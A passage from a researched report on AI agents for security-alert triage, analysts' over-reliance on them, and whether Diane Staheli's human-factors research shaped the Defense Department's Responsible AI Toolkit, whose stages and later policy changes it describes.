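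Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The system may dismiss an alert only if it finds positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. With the same model, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The team designed the system after studying errors on these same alerts, so it may do worse on new ones. Even so, the size of the improvement suggests that much of the problem came from how the agents divided and checked the work.

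Other agents make the opposite trade-off. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent detected 97.1% of real threats but rejected only 73.4% of false alarms. For password guessing, it detected 99.3% and rejected 61.0%. Such an agent would rarely miss the attack on the file server, but it might often report the contractor's misconfigured machine.

Having a person check the machine's verdicts does not remove the problem. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 analysts sort emails into malicious and harmless. Some of them saw verdicts from a Microsoft agent, including errors that Bono had planted. These analysts trusted the agent too much when it wrongly cleared a malicious email, missing it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

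Effort may be part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. But agreeing with the agent's "not malicious" verdicts also helped the analysts avoid many false alarms. Bono had told them, accurately for this test, that 95% of those verdicts were right. The results imply roughly 14 fewer false alarms for each additional missed threat. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed threat does.

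Microsoft's product goes further and closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono, who works for Microsoft, argues that reviewing them brings little benefit because analysts tend to agree with the agent. With this arrangement, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming the agent makes no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the gain fell to about three times. But analysts caught 54% of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared, and they would miss all of these if the agent closed the emails itself.

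In 2019, Gomez and colleagues described human analysts as the main drivers of understanding in cyber defense. This is no longer true for the emails that the agent closes. An organization could keep some control by having analysts judge a random sample of these emails before they see the agent's verdict. Deciding first reduces over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. Without such checks, the organization would learn about the agent's misses only when an attack came to light some other way.

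## Did this research shape Staheli's approach to responsible AI?

The research may well have influenced Staheli's approach to responsible AI, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Three years after the paper with Gomez and Mancuso, Staheli took charge of responsible AI policy for the whole Defense Department, from office software to weapons. Staheli has described the job as growing partly out of earlier work, and the department's Responsible AI Toolkit includes several practices that the Lincoln Laboratory team had used or recommended. But the department had settled its main ideas before Staheli arrived, and neither Staheli's account nor the toolkit's summary of its sources mentions the six papers.

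### What the department had already decided

The department adopted five ethical principles on February 21, 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means, among other things, that people can audit a system's methods and data sources. "Reliable" means that the department tests a system for its defined uses throughout its life. Recording where data came from and testing systems after delivery were therefore official aims more than two years before Staheli's appointment.

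Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed the principles in a memo dated May 26, 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. Hicks added six tenets for putting them into practice. Under the second, "warfighter trust", Hicks called for training and for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. Gomez and colleagues had recommended similar measures for cyber analysts, but Staheli can't take credit for the tenet as responsible AI chief because Hicks signed the memo a year before Staheli took that job.

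Hicks also told a working council, with members from more than a dozen parts of the department, to write a Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway within 150 days. It was due in late October 2021, the month Patel left. Hicks signed it about eight months late, in June 2022. The department had announced Staheli's appointment only on June 1 of that year.

The Pathway divides the work of applying the principles into 64 "lines of effort", each a task with an assigned owner. CDAO's public affairs office says Staheli "spearheaded" the document to publication, and Constellation Research lists its launch among Staheli's accomplishments. Both descriptions are consistent with Staheli having got a late document approved and released. Staheli is unlikely to have designed a plan of that size in a few weeks, and the council had been working on it since the previous year.

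Staheli had far more time to influence the toolkit, which CDAO released on November 14, 2023, about seventeen months after the appointment.

### What Staheli said about the job

Staheli addressed this question most fully in a December 19, 2022 interview, CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*. Asked what had led to the job, Staheli mentioned degrees in software engineering and human factors and a long interest in how people interact with technology, adding that AI raised new challenges in that area. Staheli said the move was, "to a certain extent", "a natural evolution of my prior work".

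In that remark, Staheli connected the job to a whole career. Staheli listed cyber security with intelligence, joint operations and homeland security among the areas that the Laboratory groups had served. The group Staheli had led most recently studied robustness, resilience, explainability and ethics, topics closer to responsible AI than the design of security displays. Staheli had also worked with CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, on a study that helped choose its first projects. In the answers, Staheli didn't mention any of the papers, the tools or the analysts who tested them, or discuss users' trust in AI.

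Staheli's plan for the toolkit sounds like the work of a user-centered designer. The first step was to find out which tools the department needed and who needed them. Staheli distinguished developers from responsible AI specialists, program managers and senior leaders, much as the BubbleNet team had separated its users into four personas. Staheli then wanted to test candidate tools in pilot programs to see how useful they were. Staheli also wanted to know how many of the Pathway's tasks the office had completed and whether its work was having an impact. But a good product manager with no background in human factors might have said the same things, and the interview is official publicity, which would naturally present a new chief as a good fit.

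The wording of a CDAO fact sheet from Staheli's first months is closer to the research. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), dated July 25, advises programs to start testing at the concept stage and keep monitoring after a system enters service, because nobody can test every operating condition in advance. It gives the purpose as "appropriate warfighter and public trust", whereas Hicks's memo had called for AI that was "trusted and trustworthy". "Appropriate" adds the idea that people can trust a system too much, a central concern of human-factors research on automation. However, the fact sheet names Staheli only as its contact, and anyone familiar with that research could have chosen the word.

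### How the toolkit works

The toolkit is a website with a long series of questions for project teams and a list of more than 70 software tools that can help answer them. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the toolkit has seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, deployment and use. Most steps belong to one of six activities whose initials spell SHIELD. For example, "set foundations" means finding the relevant laws, ethical principles and risks, and "hone operationalizations" means turning them into things a team can measure.

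Suppose a military command wants the alert-ranking program from the file-server example. At intake, according to CDAO's *SHIELD Intake*, the team looks up what went wrong in similar projects and identifies the officials who will be accountable for the risks. It also identifies the analysts who will use the program, starts talking to them, and maps how alerts move through their work. The team then considers how much direct human control the program will need.

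During ideation, the team turns a need such as "analysts must see serious alerts first" into technical requirements. It also writes "statements of concern", which are short descriptions of a risk or opportunity with an estimate of its likelihood and impact. One might be that the program will rank logins with stolen passwords too low. The team proposes ways to reduce each risk and tracks it through later stages. Under CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation*, the team must also define which responsibilities belong to the program and which to the analyst, including any that overlap.

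The third stage, CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment*, covers data and measurement. The team checks how the training data were collected and labeled, and whether they represent the network where the program will run. It decides which kind of error it would rather avoid. For alert ranking, this means weighing missed attacks against false alarms. It also considers whether a simpler tool could do the job instead of AI.

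After building or buying the program and testing its robustness, the team tries it on the real hardware in its real setting, as CDAO's *SHIELD Integration & Deployment* describes. The team also trains the analysts, checks whether the training worked, and sets up a way to report failures.

Once the program is in use, the team monitors both the software and the people using it, following the last stage of CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*. The team looks for drift, where the program's performance changes as new data differ from the data it learned from. It also looks for misuse and for "deskilling", where people lose abilities because a machine now does the work. If the analysts have stopped checking low-ranked alerts by hand, the team should discover it at this stage. The team also needs a way to switch the program off or return to an earlier version, and a plan for retiring it.

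Some of the questions are gates, which a team should settle before moving to the next stage. But each project sets its own thresholds, and CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* describes the process as voluntary, with no legal or policy authority. The department's directive on autonomous weapons does require projects to show plans for following the ethical principles and the Pathway, and a completed toolkit assessment could help them show this. The alert-ranking program is not a weapon, so its team could skip every gate without violating the directive.

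### Comparing the toolkit with the research

In the interview, Staheli did not tie any of the provisions below to the earlier research, so the last column shows how closely each provision resembles that research and whether the idea was already in department policy.

| Practice in the research | Closest provision in the toolkit | How strong is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Studying users early, as in the 37 interviews for CARINA | Talk to operational users at intake and map the workflow | Clear resemblance, and the 2020 principles and 2021 memo do not spell it out |
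| Testing with real users, as in the nine BubbleNet sessions | Test the system in its operational context, on operational hardware | Absent from this step, which does not mention users |
| Recording where data came from, as Gomez and colleagues proposed | Record how the data were collected, cleaned and transformed | Clear resemblance, but the 2020 principles already covered data sources |
| Monitoring in use, as in the 2019 proposal to keep testing sensors | Monitor drift, misuse, deskilling and users' trust | Partial resemblance, and the 2021 memo already called for real-time monitoring |

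The second row is surprising because testing with users was the main subject of the 2014 survey. If Staheli's papers had been a direct model for the toolkit, their influence should be easiest to see here. At the assessment stage, teams using the toolkit do consider related questions, such as how they will measure users' understanding of the system, but that is different from measuring whether analysts find more attacks with it.

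The term "persona" appears in both the toolkit and the BubbleNet team's work, but with different meanings. The toolkit sorts its questions by persona, so that a program manager and a data engineer see different lists. Its personas are job roles adapted from the department's catalog of cyber jobs, while the BubbleNet team's are profiles drawn from interviews.

Some smaller details of the toolkit are closer to the research than anything in the table. At the ideation stage, teams plan how to measure whether their design reduces users' cognitive load, which the 2014 survey found researchers seldom measured. At the assessment stage, they consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. At deployment, they set up dashboards for senior leaders and consider how to test whether those leaders understand the information and find it helpful. Staheli and colleagues had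 criticized the designers of security displays for neglecting this kind of test. A general checklist of AI risks could easily have omitted these points, so they suggest that someone who worked on the toolkit knew human factors well. That person could have been Staheli or one of many others.

### Common practice or Staheli's influence?

The main reason for doubt is that none of these practices was unique to Staheli's team. The team took its approach to user-centered design from an international standard, and designers in many fields work the same way. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* says the toolkit builds on sources including worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military; the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework; and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethical concerns in system design. The toolkit's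 developers also identified the tools that each ethical principle would need and surveyed the market for existing ones.

The toolkit also had many authors. Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023) attributes it to Staheli's division, the working council, and experts from universities, industry and government. The title slide of Johnson and Hanna (2024), *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, names Matthew Johnson as its chief architect. By February 20, 2024, the date of the slides, Johnson was also acting chief of responsible AI. Staheli led the division while it developed the toolkit, but that doesn't show that she shaped its details.

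The appointment itself is some evidence on the other side, because the department chose someone with this background. Sarah Flaherty, a CDAO spokesperson, told DefenseScoop that Staheli had significant experience in military research and "vast expertise in AI ethics and research, data analytics, and technology development". Flaherty also said Staheli belonged to a working group on AI assurance run by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Those official reasons do not include human factors or the work with cyber analysts. DefenseScoop also reported that Staheli had led work on human-centered AI and was interested in explainable AI and user-centered design, and USGIF lists human factors and cyber operations among Staheli's areas of experience.

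These descriptions make it likely that Staheli brought a concern for users to the job, but they are much weaker evidence of what changed as a result. The change most likely to have come from Staheli is the early study of users, because Staheli described a similar approach to planning the toolkit and the earlier policy documents did not spell it out. Even that might have come from Johnson, the council or the guidance they borrowed from.

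### What remained in 2026

On August 14, 2025, Steve Feinberg, then deputy secretary of defense, moved CDAO from his direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion", though Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and the office faster. Johnson was still chief of responsible AI and was planning new versions of the toolkit, according to *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (2025), slides posted that September. In January 2026, the department issued an AI strategy that redefined "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as Defense One (2026) reported. The strategy rules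 out models with ideological "tuning" and requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". It also creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements that slow the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board could presumably waive requirements in the Pathway, which is department policy, while the toolkit was already voluntary. CDAO's *Responsible AI* page still directed readers to both documents in July 2026. By September, CDAO's *Leadership* page listed no chief of responsible AI, but it covers only senior posts, so a smaller team may still be doing the work.
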